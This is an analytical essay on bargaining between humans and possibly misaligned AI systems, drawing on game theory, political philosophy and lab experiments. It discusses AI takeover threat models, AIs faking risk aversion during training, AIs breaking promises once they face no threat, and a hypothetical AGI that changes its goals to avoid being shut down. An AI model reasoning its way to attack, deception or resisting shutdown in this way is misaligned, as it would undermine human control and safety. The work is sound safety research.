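This curve rises quickly and never reaches 1. An AI with this utility would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. Even total control of the universe is worth at most 1, so if a takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the attempt is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise, it prefers their offer when 0.51 × u(w) is greater than 0.5, which requires a promised payment of about $394. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

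By the same arithmetic, no payment can deter an AI that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. An AI that is 95 percent sure of its payment and 99 percent sure of victory will attack however large the payment is. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes that weaker risk-averse systems can first help people align the stronger ones.

Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. The example AI would give up a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 for a 51 percent chance of $394, but a much more risk-averse AI would try to steal the $10. Developers have wide room to err toward too little risk aversion. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need to be offered about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which may still be less than its work is worth.

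Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and found that caution learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomical stakes.

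In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a risk-averse character instead of training the model on gambles. They wrote short first-person descriptions, including the utility function above, and trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as though they were always given the description. They then changed the form of the test, for instance by placing the decision within a longer task. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the choice the formula requires in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting every favorable gamble near the point of indifference, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward.

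These are promising results about choices in hypothetical scenarios. They don't show what a capable system would do with a real chance of taking over, especially if it had learned to fake caution during training.

That possibility came up repeatedly in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*. One commenter thought that risk aversion might make a deceptive AI too cautious to accept deals. They also saw some value in AI systems that gamble, because a failed takeover attempt would alarm people more than a confession that the AI was paid to make. Thornley replied that an AI would only attempt a takeover if it had a real chance of winning, perhaps above 1 percent, and that this was a large risk to take for the sake of evidence.

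Alex Mallen objected that payments can only buy work as good as the buyer can measure, which is a serious limitation in safety research. Steven Byrnes warned that an AI that cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars may give pleasing advice that later proves disastrous. Thornley proposed a steady wage for good conduct, plus a bonus that developers would pay only once they could judge the advice properly. This improves the incentive, but the AI must expect developers to judge its work correctly and pay it years later. Mallen preferred to treat risk aversion as a fallback in case developers fail to give an AI good goals, and Thornley said he saw it much the same way.

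An agent that fears losses may also fear leaving its rivals in place. Forethought's example AI would give up an almost certain and unlimited gain to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. If it thinks that people or other AI systems might cause such an outcome, restraint looks riskier than takeover. Thornley and MacAskill answer that such an AI cares nearly as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing it, so it would still prefer a likely payment that it can spend on reducing the harm to a less likely takeover.

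Wei Dai questioned whether developers can fix the shape of the curve in advance. If an all-out war will decide everything, resources are almost worthless to an AI until it has nearly enough to win, and then each extra unit becomes extremely valuable. An AI with modest wants would have increasing returns over that range, and half the pool might be useless to it. Thornley accepted this for an AI that sees winning the war as its only protection, but thought that even a small chance of using resources to limit the damage would make it cautious again. How much an AI values a sure share therefore depends partly on how safe it expects to be while holding it.

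## What rough equality of strength contributes

Suppose A's win probability rises to 0.9 while each side would still waste 10 by fighting. The bargaining range then runs from 80 to 100, compared with 40 to 60 at even odds. Both ranges are 20 units wide because the width depends only on how much a fight would waste. So some settlement can suit both rivals even if they aren't equally strong. Powell reports in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) that Fearon even found, in a 1992 conference paper, that changing the distribution of power doesn't affect the likelihood of war.

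Rough equality means a balance of strength in which no party can expect to win with light losses or with near certainty. The odds don't have to be even. A and B are still roughly equal if A would win 70 percent of the time but with heavy losses. Losses matter as well as odds, because a large state might be almost sure of defeating a small one and still lose several cities to its missiles. A settlement can exist without equality in this sense, so if equality helps at all, it must do so in some way other than making a settlement possible.

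### Shares, costs and the spread of outcomes

Equality protects the weaker side's share. At even odds, B would fight rather than accept less than 40. When A's win probability is 0.9, B expects to gain nothing from a fight, so it would accept any share, and A would give it at most 20. If A grows stronger still, B expects to do worse by fighting than by surrendering the whole pool.

The example favors B by assuming that a weak rival can do as much damage as a strong one. If fighting the weaker B costs A only 2, A rejects any share below 88, which leaves B at most 12. As A's win probability approaches 1 and its costs approach zero, the minimum A will accept approaches the whole pool. Goldstein compares this extreme to people stepping on ant-hills. He thinks strategic models of conflict are uninformative here, because the cost of conflict falls as the gap in power grows.

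Equality also makes the result of a fight harder to predict. Counting the whole pool as 1, the variance of a gamble on it is p(1 − p), which is highest at even odds, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. The risk-averse agent with square-root utility values a chance p of getting 100 units as much as 100p² units for certain, so it would give up to 100p(1 − p) units of its average winnings, or 100 times the variance, to avoid the gamble. The last column of the table gives the bargaining range for two such agents.

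| A's win probability | p(1 − p) | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting: linear utility, costs of 10 each | The same: square-root utility, no costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 40 to 60 | 25 to 75 |
| **0.7** | 0.21 | 60 to 80 | 49 to 91 |
| **0.9** | 0.09 | 80 to 100 | 81 to 99 |

For the square-root agents, the range of acceptable settlements is almost three times as wide at even odds as when one side has a 0.9 chance of winning. So equality makes a settlement easier to find if the rivals dislike risk, or if equals do each other more damage than unequal rivals do, but neither condition has to hold for a given pair.

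### Hobbes and Hume

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether equality leads to war or to justice. Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that it leads to war. He claims that people are nearly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others. This equality produces "equality of hope in the attaining of our ends," so two people who want something they cannot both enjoy become enemies. Each also has reason to fear that others will band together to take what he has. For Hobbes, the most reasonable protection is to master other people before they attack, and to continue until nobody is left who could endanger him.

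David Hume drew nearly the opposite lesson in the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist or to make humans feel their resentment. Hume thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could own no property. Rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them, and a party with nothing to fear from another gains nothing by accepting such rules. Nietzsche later wrote that justice begins between parties of about equal power. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) use that passage as the starting point for an experiment in *When Parity Promotes Peace*.

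Hobbes and Hume are partly answering different questions. Hobbes asks what equals will do when neither can rely on the other, while Hume asks whether a much stronger party has any reason to restrain itself. Someone could agree with both and hold that rough equality is necessary but not sufficient for mutual restraint.

Besides equality, Hobbes assumes that the rivals can't share what they want and that striking first is the best defense. A and B were equally strong in both earlier payoff tables, but they had a peaceful equilibrium only in the table where surprise gave the smaller advantage.

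In a later chapter, Hobbes himself treats inequality as a danger. He argues that a small group can't protect its members, because a few extra fighters on the other side are enough to decide the outcome, which encourages an invasion. A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious enough to tempt him to attack. This is an argument for deterrence through rough equality. Hobbes also describes kings as permanently armed against each other, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. He thinks this does less harm than a war of all individuals against each other, because it also protects the work of the kings' subjects.

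Hume's condition is weaker than equality, because B only has to be able to hurt A, not beat it. If A is sure to win but would lose 10 units by fighting, it will give up as much as 10 to avoid the fight. But it may leave B nothing if B has more to lose. B's power to hurt A gives A a reason to bargain, and B's share depends on how the bargaining goes.

### Low, moderate and high power

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, and sort them into three classes by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system however much its interests conflict with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, which its owners could turn off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. A moderate-power system has roughly human-level abilities,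 with a wide margin in both directions. It has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but would risk a great deal in an all-out conflict.

Salib and Goldstein think that laws and other incentives can make a real difference only to moderately powerful systems. Low-power and high-power systems are the same case with the sides reversed, since in both, one party can impose its will without considering what the other might do. Either party has to consider holding back only when both might lose.

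Roughly equal agents may still attack each other. Salib and Goldstein model humans and moderately powerful AI systems as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, an attack includes shutting a system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For an AI system, it includes anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. A player who attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Each side also has reason to make its attack as complete as possible, because a rival that survives might regroup and strike back.

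The result depends on the payoffs, which Salib and Goldstein chose to represent a world where attacking is easier than defending. They accept that the relationship could instead be a stag hunt, or a game of chicken, in which each player would rather give way than have both attack. They also note that humans' much larger starting resources might reduce what an AI system could get by holding back while humans attack. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these situations to escape. Moderate power makes restraint worth considering, but whether restraint is the best choice depends on how much each side would gain by attacking.

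The boundary of the high-power class is also hard to draw. Salib and Goldstein argue that even a superintelligent system might not belong there, because of comparative advantage: an agent that is better than another at every task can still gain by leaving the other the tasks where its own lead is smallest. Such a system could have a reason to keep people alive long after it had surpassed them. But this reason may protect people less than fear of a fight would, because an agent that values its rival's work might still take everything the rival owns except what it needs to keep working.

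### Power and possessions

Scholars of international relations have a dispute similar to the one between Hobbes and Hume. One school expects peace when states are evenly matched, because each restrains the others, while another expects it when one state is far stronger. A. F. K. Organski, who belonged to the second school, argued that the stronger state can get what it wants without fighting and that the weaker one would be foolish to fight.

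Powell points out that both schools have identified a real effect. As a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand. Its rival knows this and demands more, which gives the weaker state more reason to resist. To find out which effect is stronger, he built a model in which two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make another, or attack. Both know the odds of winning, but neither knows how heavily the other would weigh the damage from a war.

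The effect of roughly equal strength on the risk of war depends on how the states' strengths compare with what they already hold. A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from a war than from the existing division. When power and possessions roughly match, neither state is dissatisfied and the probability of war is zero. As the gap between power and possessions widens, war generally becomes more likely.

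If war reduces each side's payoff by at least 10, an equal split is safe, as before, while A's probability of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6. But if an earlier settlement gave A 80 and B only 20, that split is safe while the probability is between 0.7 and 0.9. Equal strength would then be dangerous, because B might expect as much as 40 from a war, twice what it has.

A gap between strength and holdings leads to war only because the satisfied state doesn't know how much it must concede. Suppose A and B each hold 50, B is satisfied, and A has a 0.8 probability of winning a war. B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that fighting would reduce A's payoff by 10, leaving A with an expected 70, and a 60 percent chance that it would reduce A's payoff by 40, leaving A with an expected 40. B can guarantee peace by giving up 20, which leaves it with 30. If B concedes nothing, it has a 40 percent chance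 of a war worth 10 to it and a 60 percent chance of keeping its 50, for an average of 34. So B concedes nothing and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

These results contradict both schools. An even balance is safest only when the existing division is also even. A large imbalance is safe if the weaker state already has little, but in Powell's model war is most likely when power is highly skewed. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman used a different model of bargaining and found that war is least likely when power is uneven and that dissatisfaction with the existing division makes no difference. Powell's results might depend on his model's assumptions that there are only two states, that their relative strength never changes, and that gaining territory makes neither of them stronger.

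The historical studies that Powell reviews, which run to 1994, are just as divided:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Siverson and Tennefoss | An even balance is more peaceful |
| Kim; Moul | A large imbalance is more peaceful |
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | An even balance was more peaceful in the nineteenth century, and a large imbalance in the twentieth |
| Maoz; Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman | No significant relation |
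| Mansfield | War is least likely at both extremes |

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods and kinds of dispute. Moul looked at how serious disputes between European great powers escalated between 1815 and 1939, while Siverson and Tennefoss studied international conflict more widely from 1815 to 1965. But if Powell is right, even studies with perfect data on armies and economies would get mixed results, because the same balance of strength is safe for one pair of states and dangerous for another. A better test would also have to measure how much each state gets from the existing order, which is much harder than measuring military strength.

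Powell's model also suggests why some scholars see danger when a rising state catches up with a leading one. The two are then about equal in strength, but the leading state may still hold most of what it won when it was stronger. Robert Gilpin, whom Powell cites, attributes the great wars over international leadership to this kind of mismatch.

### Replacing a fight with a coin flip

Kimbrough and colleagues tested the effect of equality in a laboratory, where they could set each side's strength exactly. They had 180 students at an American private university compete in pairs for a prize of 100 tokens. In a fight, each player chose how much to spend and got none of it back, win or lose. A player's chance of winning was their spending multiplied by their strength, divided by the sum of that product for both players. Some pairs could avoid the fight by agreeing to flip a fair coin for the prize.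 The result of the flip was binding, so the experiment did not test whether the loser would keep their word.

In some sessions one player was 1.5 times as strong as the other, and in the rest it was four times as strong. If both players want as much money as possible, each should spend 24 in the closer contest and 16 in the lopsided one. The stronger player can then expect to earn 36 from the closer contest and 64 from the lopsided one. Since the coin flip is worth 50 on average, the stronger player should accept it in the first case and refuse it in the second. The weaker player should accept it in both. The stronger player should start refusing the coin flip once it is about 2.4 times as strong as the weaker one.

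Each student played 15 rounds with one partner, then 15 with another in the opposite role. Pairs with access to the coin fought 40 percent of the time in the closer contest, where the theory predicted no fights, and 63 percent of the time in the lopsided one, where it predicted that every pair would fight. The stronger player usually started the fight, and the weaker one rarely did.

The coin raised the average amount left after the players' spending from 44.9 to 75.8 in the closer contest and from 54.8 to 76.1 in the lopsided one. Equality made peace more common, but by less than the theory predicted. Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that fairness or spite explains the difference, since fairness would have reduced fighting in both contests and spite would have increased it in both. They suggest that students made mistakes, which could only move the rates inward from the predicted zero and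 100 percent. The stronger player also had little at stake, since the better choice was worth only 14 tokens more on average.

The experiment gave the students only an equal division to accept or reject. Kimbrough and colleagues note that a suitably biased coin would be acceptable to both players, whatever their strengths. The coin could give the stronger player anywhere from a 64 to a 96 percent chance of winning the toss in the lopsided contest, and from 36 to 84 percent in the closer one. The second range is wider because more evenly matched players spend more on fighting, so they save more by avoiding it.

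The students' choices therefore fit Powell's argument well. The stronger player in a lopsided pair fights because a fair coin gives it less than it could win by fighting, and a biased coin would remove that reason. Equality still has a practical advantage, because two players who know they are about equally strong can settle on a fair coin without measuring anything, while unequal players have to agree on how unequal they are before they can choose the right bias.

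### When equals arm more

Equality can also increase the resources needed to keep the peace. In *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) study two countries like those in their earlier model over two periods. A war destroys some of the resources and ends all trade, but the winner no longer needs weapons. A settlement avoids those losses, but the countries must arm again in the next period because neither can commit in advance to how it will divide resources then.

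If war is destructive enough or the countries gain enough from trade, peace is stable however their initial resources are distributed. Otherwise, peace is stable only if one country starts with considerably more than the other.

The total gains from trade are largest between countries of equal size, which favors peace between them. But each country arms more when its rival does, and together they arm most heavily when they are similar in size, so a country saves the most on arms by eliminating a rival of equal size. Even if both would be better off at peace than at war, one can still gain by attacking while the other expects a settlement.

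Two unequal countries spend less on weapons than two equal ones, so the larger would save little by conquering the smaller. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade and has little to gain from an attack. Countries that care a great deal about the future have more reason to fight now, because the savings from a victory come later.

A and B faced the same danger when each had to spend 12 on weapons and guards. Whether equality creates that danger depends on the details. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a model by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón in which a more even distribution makes peace more likely, and another by Alberto Vesperoni and Anil Yildizparlak in which inequality makes peace more likely. They attribute much of the difference between these results and their own to their focus on trade and on peaceful bargaining between armed countries over time.

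### Attacks that cost almost nothing

In all of these models, the weaker side can offer something to avoid a fight. Some animals seem to do a simple version of this by giving up. Kimbrough and colleagues cite evidence from many species that contests over resources are shorter when the competitors are less evenly matched. A common explanation is that each animal judges the other's strength, and a clearly outmatched animal quits to avoid wasting effort.

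Among chimpanzees, giving up may not save an outnumbered victim. The primatologist Richard Wrangham developed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain why groups of males sometimes kill members of neighboring communities. He proposed that they attack mainly when several of them find a lone or badly outnumbered victim, because they can then kill it at little risk to themselves. Killing a rival also weakens the neighboring community in later contests over territory. Even if the two communities are fairly evenly matched, that does not protect a chimpanzee who meets a raiding party alone.

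Organski's reasoning fails here because the victim has nothing to concede. A weak state can survive by handing over a province, but the raiders benefit from the victim's death itself. A large imbalance is most dangerous for the weaker side when the stronger side can eliminate it with little effort or risk, and gains more from doing so than from taking what it has. The same danger arises whenever an agent expects a surviving rival to threaten it later.

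## Cooperation for one's own goals and altruism

Two evenly matched chimpanzee communities may keep their distance for years without any goodwill. Similarly, a person or AI system that keeps the peace with an equal may be protecting its own goals or may care what happens to the other side, and its conduct looks the same in both cases.

### Two motives

A cooperates instrumentally with B when it does so to further its own goals. An altruistic A wants B's good for B's sake, so it would give something up for B and expect nothing back. An agent can have both motives at once.

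According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the philosopher David Gauthier called preferences "non-tuistic" (from the Latin for "you") if they leave out the other party's well-being. An agent that wants the pool to build hospitals can have non-tuistic preferences toward its rival.

Tomasik thinks compromise matters even to someone who does not care at all about the other factions' goals, or who fears them. He has serious reservations about human settlement of space, but he would let others pursue it in the hope that they will maintain safeguards against future suffering. Clifton and colleagues similarly write that research on cooperative AI aims to help agents cooperate better given the preferences they already have, not to make them prosocial. They add that this research might also help self-interested developers credibly commit to building prosocial agents.

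### How much altruism it takes

Suppose A values each outcome at its own payoff plus w times B's payoff, where a payoff is resources minus losses from conflict. If w is 0, A is indifferent to B. If w is 1, A values B's payoff as much as its own, and if w is negative, A is spiteful.

Under an equal split, A values peace at 50 + 50w. In a fight that A wins with probability p, A expects 100p − 10 for itself and B expects 100(1 − p) − 10, which is 90 − 100p. A refrains as long as

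50 + 50w ≥ 100p − 10 + w(90 − 100p).

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives 60 − 40w ≥ 100p(1 − w). If w is less than 1, A therefore refrains while

p ≤ (60 − 40w) / (100(1 − w)).

| Weight w on B's payoff | Value of peace to A | Value of a fight at even odds | Highest win probability at which A refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 25 | 20 | 0.53 |
| **0** | 50 | 40 | 0.60 |
| **0.25** | 62.5 | 50 | 0.67 |
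| **0.5** | 75 | 60 | 0.80 |
| **2/3** | 83.3 | 66.7 | 1.00 |

When w is at least 2/3, A refrains even when it is sure to win. At even odds, every agent in the table refrains, including the spiteful one. A long peace between equals is therefore very weak evidence that either cares about the other.

The formula is equivalent to p ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + w)/(1 − w), where 0.1 is the fraction of the pool that each side loses by fighting. If fighting wasted nothing, the limit would be 0.5 for every w below 1. Seizing B's half would then only move resources from B to A, and A would rather have them itself if it values B's units even slightly less than its own. So altruism restrains A here only by making it care about B's losses from the fight.

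This changes if resources have diminishing returns. Suppose both agents have square-root utility and A gives weight w to B's utility. If w exceeds 0.41, A will turn down a victory even if it is certain and would use up no resources, because B's half is worth much more to B than it would be to A, which already has the other half.

Altruism can also change the game the agents play. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a surprise attack wins 70 percent of the time, attacking an agent that holds back is worth 60 + 20w to A, and refraining is worth 50 + 50w, so refraining is better when w is above 1/3. But if B attacks, A does better to fight back unless w is at least 1. Two moderately altruistic agents therefore face a stag hunt, and they may fight because each fears the other. If w is 0.5, each holds back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too.

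An altruist may also have to accept less. At even odds, A with w = 0.5 would accept a share of 20 rather than fight, while a purely self-serving A would insist on 40. If B cares nothing for A, B can use this to demand almost 80. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Dimock raises a similar objection to theories that base morality on bargaining: if bargainers' concern for others counts in the negotiation, other people can exploit it. Dimock thinks this is a particular problem for women, since most cultures train them to put other people's well-being first.

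### Where the motives come apart

A nearly certain win removes most of the risk that restrains a self-serving agent. If A has a 95 percent chance of winning, it expects 85 from a fight and 50 from peace, so it attacks if w = 0. It also attacks if w = 0.5, because it values the fight at 82.5 and peace at 75. A keeps the peace only if w is above about 0.64, so an attack shows that A's concern for B is limited, but not that it is absent.

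Suppose instead that A can secretly drain B's half of the pool, gaining 5 while B loses 12 because some is wasted. If B finds out, they fight at even odds. A self-serving A drains the pool whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. With w = 0.5, A leaves it alone even if B could never find out, because half of 12 is more than 5. But if the theft wasted nothing, B would lose only 5, and this partly altruistic A would steal too. So an undetectable breach is a good test of altruism only if it hurts the victim much more than it helps the thief.

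In the last encounter, A has no future cooperation to lose. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a self-serving A attacks, while an A with w above 1/3 refrains if it expects B to refrain. If two self-serving agents both know which encounter is the last, each expects the other to attack in it, so neither has future cooperation to protect in the encounter before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter, so they attack from the start. A successful takeover also makes an encounter effectively the last, because the loser can no longer retaliate.

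If B is too weak to win or do any damage, a self-serving A takes all 100. An altruistic A refrains if w, the weight it gives B's welfare, is at least 50/(50 + b), where b is what B loses in the attack besides its share. If b is 10, w must be at least 0.83. If the attack would also kill B, making b 100, a weight of 1/3 is enough. An agent with modest concern for others may therefore refrain from killing a weaker agent but still rob it.

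These tests are hard to run on a real agent because an observer can't easily convince it that a breach would go undetected. If the agent suspects somebody is watching, it has a self-serving reason to behave well.

### Reciprocity and fairness

Some motives fall between these two or combine them. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favor helping unrelated individuals. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps. A rescue attempt carries a one-in-twenty risk that both he and the rescuer drown. If the two later trade places, each has reduced his risk of dying from one in two to about one in ten over the two rescues. Helping can spread if such situations recur and helpers can avoid or punish those who never return the favor.

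Biologists define altruism by its effects on survival and reproduction, so a helper can be altruistic in Trivers's sense whatever he wants. Selection favors the rescue because of the expected return, but Trivers argued that it does so partly through emotions such as sympathy, gratitude and guilt. A rescuer who acts out of sympathy wants the other man to live and may never think about repayment, so he is altruistic in the sense used here, however that sympathy evolved. If he only wanted to earn a favor, he would be cooperating instrumentally, and would let a stranger drown if nobody was watching and he expected never to see the man again.

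Fairness is a different kind of motive. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two agents, A's utility is

A's payoff − α × (B's lead over A) − β × (A's lead over B).

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β), and that β is less than 1. An equal split has no gap and is worth 50 to A. A certain victory gives A 90 and leaves B with −10, a gap of 100, so it is worth 90 − 100β to A. If β is at least 0.4, A refrains from attacking even when it is sure to win.

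This stops looking like altruism when A is behind. Suppose A has 20 and B has 80, and A can spend 10 of its own units to destroy 30 of B's. This would shrink the gap from 60 to 40, and A does it if α is above 0.5. An altruist would never do this, because it reduces both payoffs. An agent that cares about fairness may therefore be dangerous to its neighbor under an unequal split, even though it is safe under an equal one.

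### Honor

An agent may also value keeping its word. Suppose A counts breaking an agreement to keep the equal split as a loss of h. A then keeps the agreement as long as p ≤ (60 + h)/100, so if h is at least 40, A keeps it even when sure to win. B's welfare doesn't appear in this calculation. Such an agent may keep a promise to someone it despises, or a promise to do harm, and still attack someone to whom it promised nothing.

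Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems would probably lack this motive in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first ask why people often keep a promise after the other side has done its part and can't help them any further. The usual explanation is that a good reputation attracts partners. But its benefits lie far in the future, so it would have been hard for people to evolve to keep promises only when their reputation is at stake. It was easier for them to evolve an instinctive dislike of lying and cheating.

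On this account, honor is a shortcut that evolution happened to find. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would find the same shortcut. A capable system could pursue the benefits of a good reputation by calculation alone. They also point out that human honor is unreliable. Not every culture extends it to strangers, and European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

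One reply is that developers aren't limited to what evolution could find, since they can reward promise-keeping directly and train models on an enormous amount of writing by people who admire it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems trained to talk like honorable humans may keep their deals. But they expect systems to stop doing so as they become superintelligent, and they compare such a system to an adult who feels no duty to keep a promise made at age four. They also think that even if training left some lasting preference about promises, keeping people free and flourishing would almost surely not be the best way to satisfy it. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that honor would survive this change, but whether it would depends partly on how training works, which we can't learn from an analogy with evolution.

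Another reply is that much human promise-keeping comes from institutions such as contract law, which people adopted because they were useful. AI systems that need partners might adopt similar rules. But this practical reason to keep promises would last only as long as they needed partners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that a superintelligence would have no such reason, since nobody could punish it. Their argument applies to an agent more powerful than all its rivals, whereas a roughly equal agent still has something to lose by breaking its word, even if it has no sense of honor.

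### Becoming trustworthy on purpose

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that self-interest gives people a reason to become trustworthy. He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer does whatever best serves its interests at each moment. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements, even when it would gain by breaking one, as long as it expects its partners to keep them too. If people can tell the two apart, they will cooperate only with constrained maximizers, so it is in a person's interest to be one.

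How well this works depends on how accurately people recognize each other. Suppose A faces the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B is a constrained maximizer who always recognizes its own kind. B also spots a straightforward maximizer with probability t and attacks it. A gets 50 if it is constrained. If it is straightforward, it gets 60 when B is fooled and 40 when B is not, for an average of 60 − 20t. Being constrained is therefore better if t is above 0.5. If a surprise attack would win 95 percent of the time instead of 70, t must be above 0.78. The larger the first-strike advantage, the more accurately agents must recognize each other before it is better to be constrained.

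Constrained maximizers need not care about their partners' welfare, but they would keep an agreement even in a last encounter or when a breach would go undetected. It is hard to explain why they would. A has a good reason to acquire this disposition before B decides whether to trust A, but once B has acted, A would do better to abandon it. Gauthier holds that if the disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators doubt this. The philosopher Jean Hampton raised a related problem for Hobbes, that whatever kept people from cooperating before their agreement, whether passion or calculation, should also make them break it afterward.

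A stronger solution is for the agent to change what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI system that cares only about making paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. It could promise to respect their welfare, but it would break that promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and they would probably realize this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being turned off would.

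If others can see an agent's goals and treat it accordingly, the agent can't simply keep its old goals and act as though it had new ones. Miller and colleagues therefore give three conditions that should hold in most cases of this kind of goal change: the agent must expect that changing its goals will serve the old ones better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part.

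A and B could use this method to escape the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 40 when both have w = 0. If both visibly change to w = 0.5, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, and each gets 50 by its original standard. If only A changes, B still attacks whatever A does, so A gains nothing.

An agent could also give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. Miller and colleagues point out that if everyone knows an agent can do this and it declines, it looks dishonest. Reputation also becomes less reliable, because an agent that cheats can rewrite itself afterward and attract new partners.

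They doubt that an agent would want to be honest about everything. In their example, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the system can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the enemy infers from its silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. If everyone knows the system can lie, the enemy learns nothing from what it says and only raids the surrounding fields. The defender may do better on average in the second case. An agent that commits only to keeping certain agreements avoids this problem.

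If the change is real, the agent now values B's good as an end in itself and so fits the definition of altruism, even though it acquired this goal for a self-serving reason. It also no longer protects its old goals, as another of the paper's examples shows. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance in which each values both products equally. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, even though this means ridding the universe of paperclips, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips.

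To prevent this, the first system could have included a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. But an agent that keeps such ties to its old goals may be harder to trust, and its partners will worry that it has faked the change or hidden some way to reverse it. An agent far stronger than everyone around it has no reason to change its goals. So agents are most likely to take this route to altruism while others are still strong enough to matter.

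### Whether mutual advantage amounts to morality

Gauthier meant his theory to be about morality, not peace treaties. He wanted to show that morality consists of the rules that rational agents would agree to for their mutual advantage, so that even a person with no concern for others has reason to be moral. In 2013 he revised the account with a principle called maximin proportionate gain. It measures each party's gain from cooperation as a fraction of the most that party could gain, then selects the outcome in which the smallest fraction is as large as possible.

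If each side's payoff from fighting sets the starting point and the two are equally likely to win, A can get between 40 and 60, and the principle selects an equal split. If A would win 70 percent of the time, the range is 60 to 80, and the principle gives A 70 and B 30. A gets 70 only because of what it could do to B. *Morals by Agreement* tries to prevent power from counting in this way by adding the Lockean proviso, which says that no party may improve its starting position by making others worse off. A non-aggression agreement contains no such condition.

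Critics often complain that the theory gives the wrong reason for being moral. If A robs B, the theory treats this as a mistake about A's own interests, which might explain why A feels foolish but not why A should feel guilty. Gauthier answers that people who live under mutually beneficial arrangements come to care about those they cooperate with. This may well be true of humans, but it relies on human psychology and gives no reason to expect the same of rational agents in general.

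The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that a theory of this kind is unstable because self-interested people, once they have made an agreement, will look for ways to break it without being caught. Cross (2001) reviews the dispute in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*. Gauthier replied that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff thought the outcome depended on how widespread cheating became. Cross considers the question open and finds it a strange basis for deciding what justice is. In his reading, Barry's deeper point is that justice is supposed to overcome self-interest, not organize it more efficiently.

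Barry's other objection is that if justice is a bargain for mutual advantage, nobody owes anything to a person who can neither contribute to the bargain nor threaten it. According to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), Barry held that justice requires impartial concern for others whether or not we depend on them. Albert Weale has argued that justice can involve both impartiality and mutual advantage, but *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* argues that the two are incompatible and sides with Barry. They clearly conflict in the case of the powerless B, where mutual advantage lets A take everything.

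Peter Vanderschraaf tried to answer this objection in *Strategic Justice* (2019). *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) explains Vanderschraaf's model, in which people meet repeatedly in pairs and chance decides each time who produces a good and who receives a share. Some recipients can destroy the good if they dislike the offer, while others can do nothing. Everyone will sometimes be helpless, so everyone does better if producers always share half. If a producer keeps too much, others punish that person by refusing to share with them later and by rejecting their offers.

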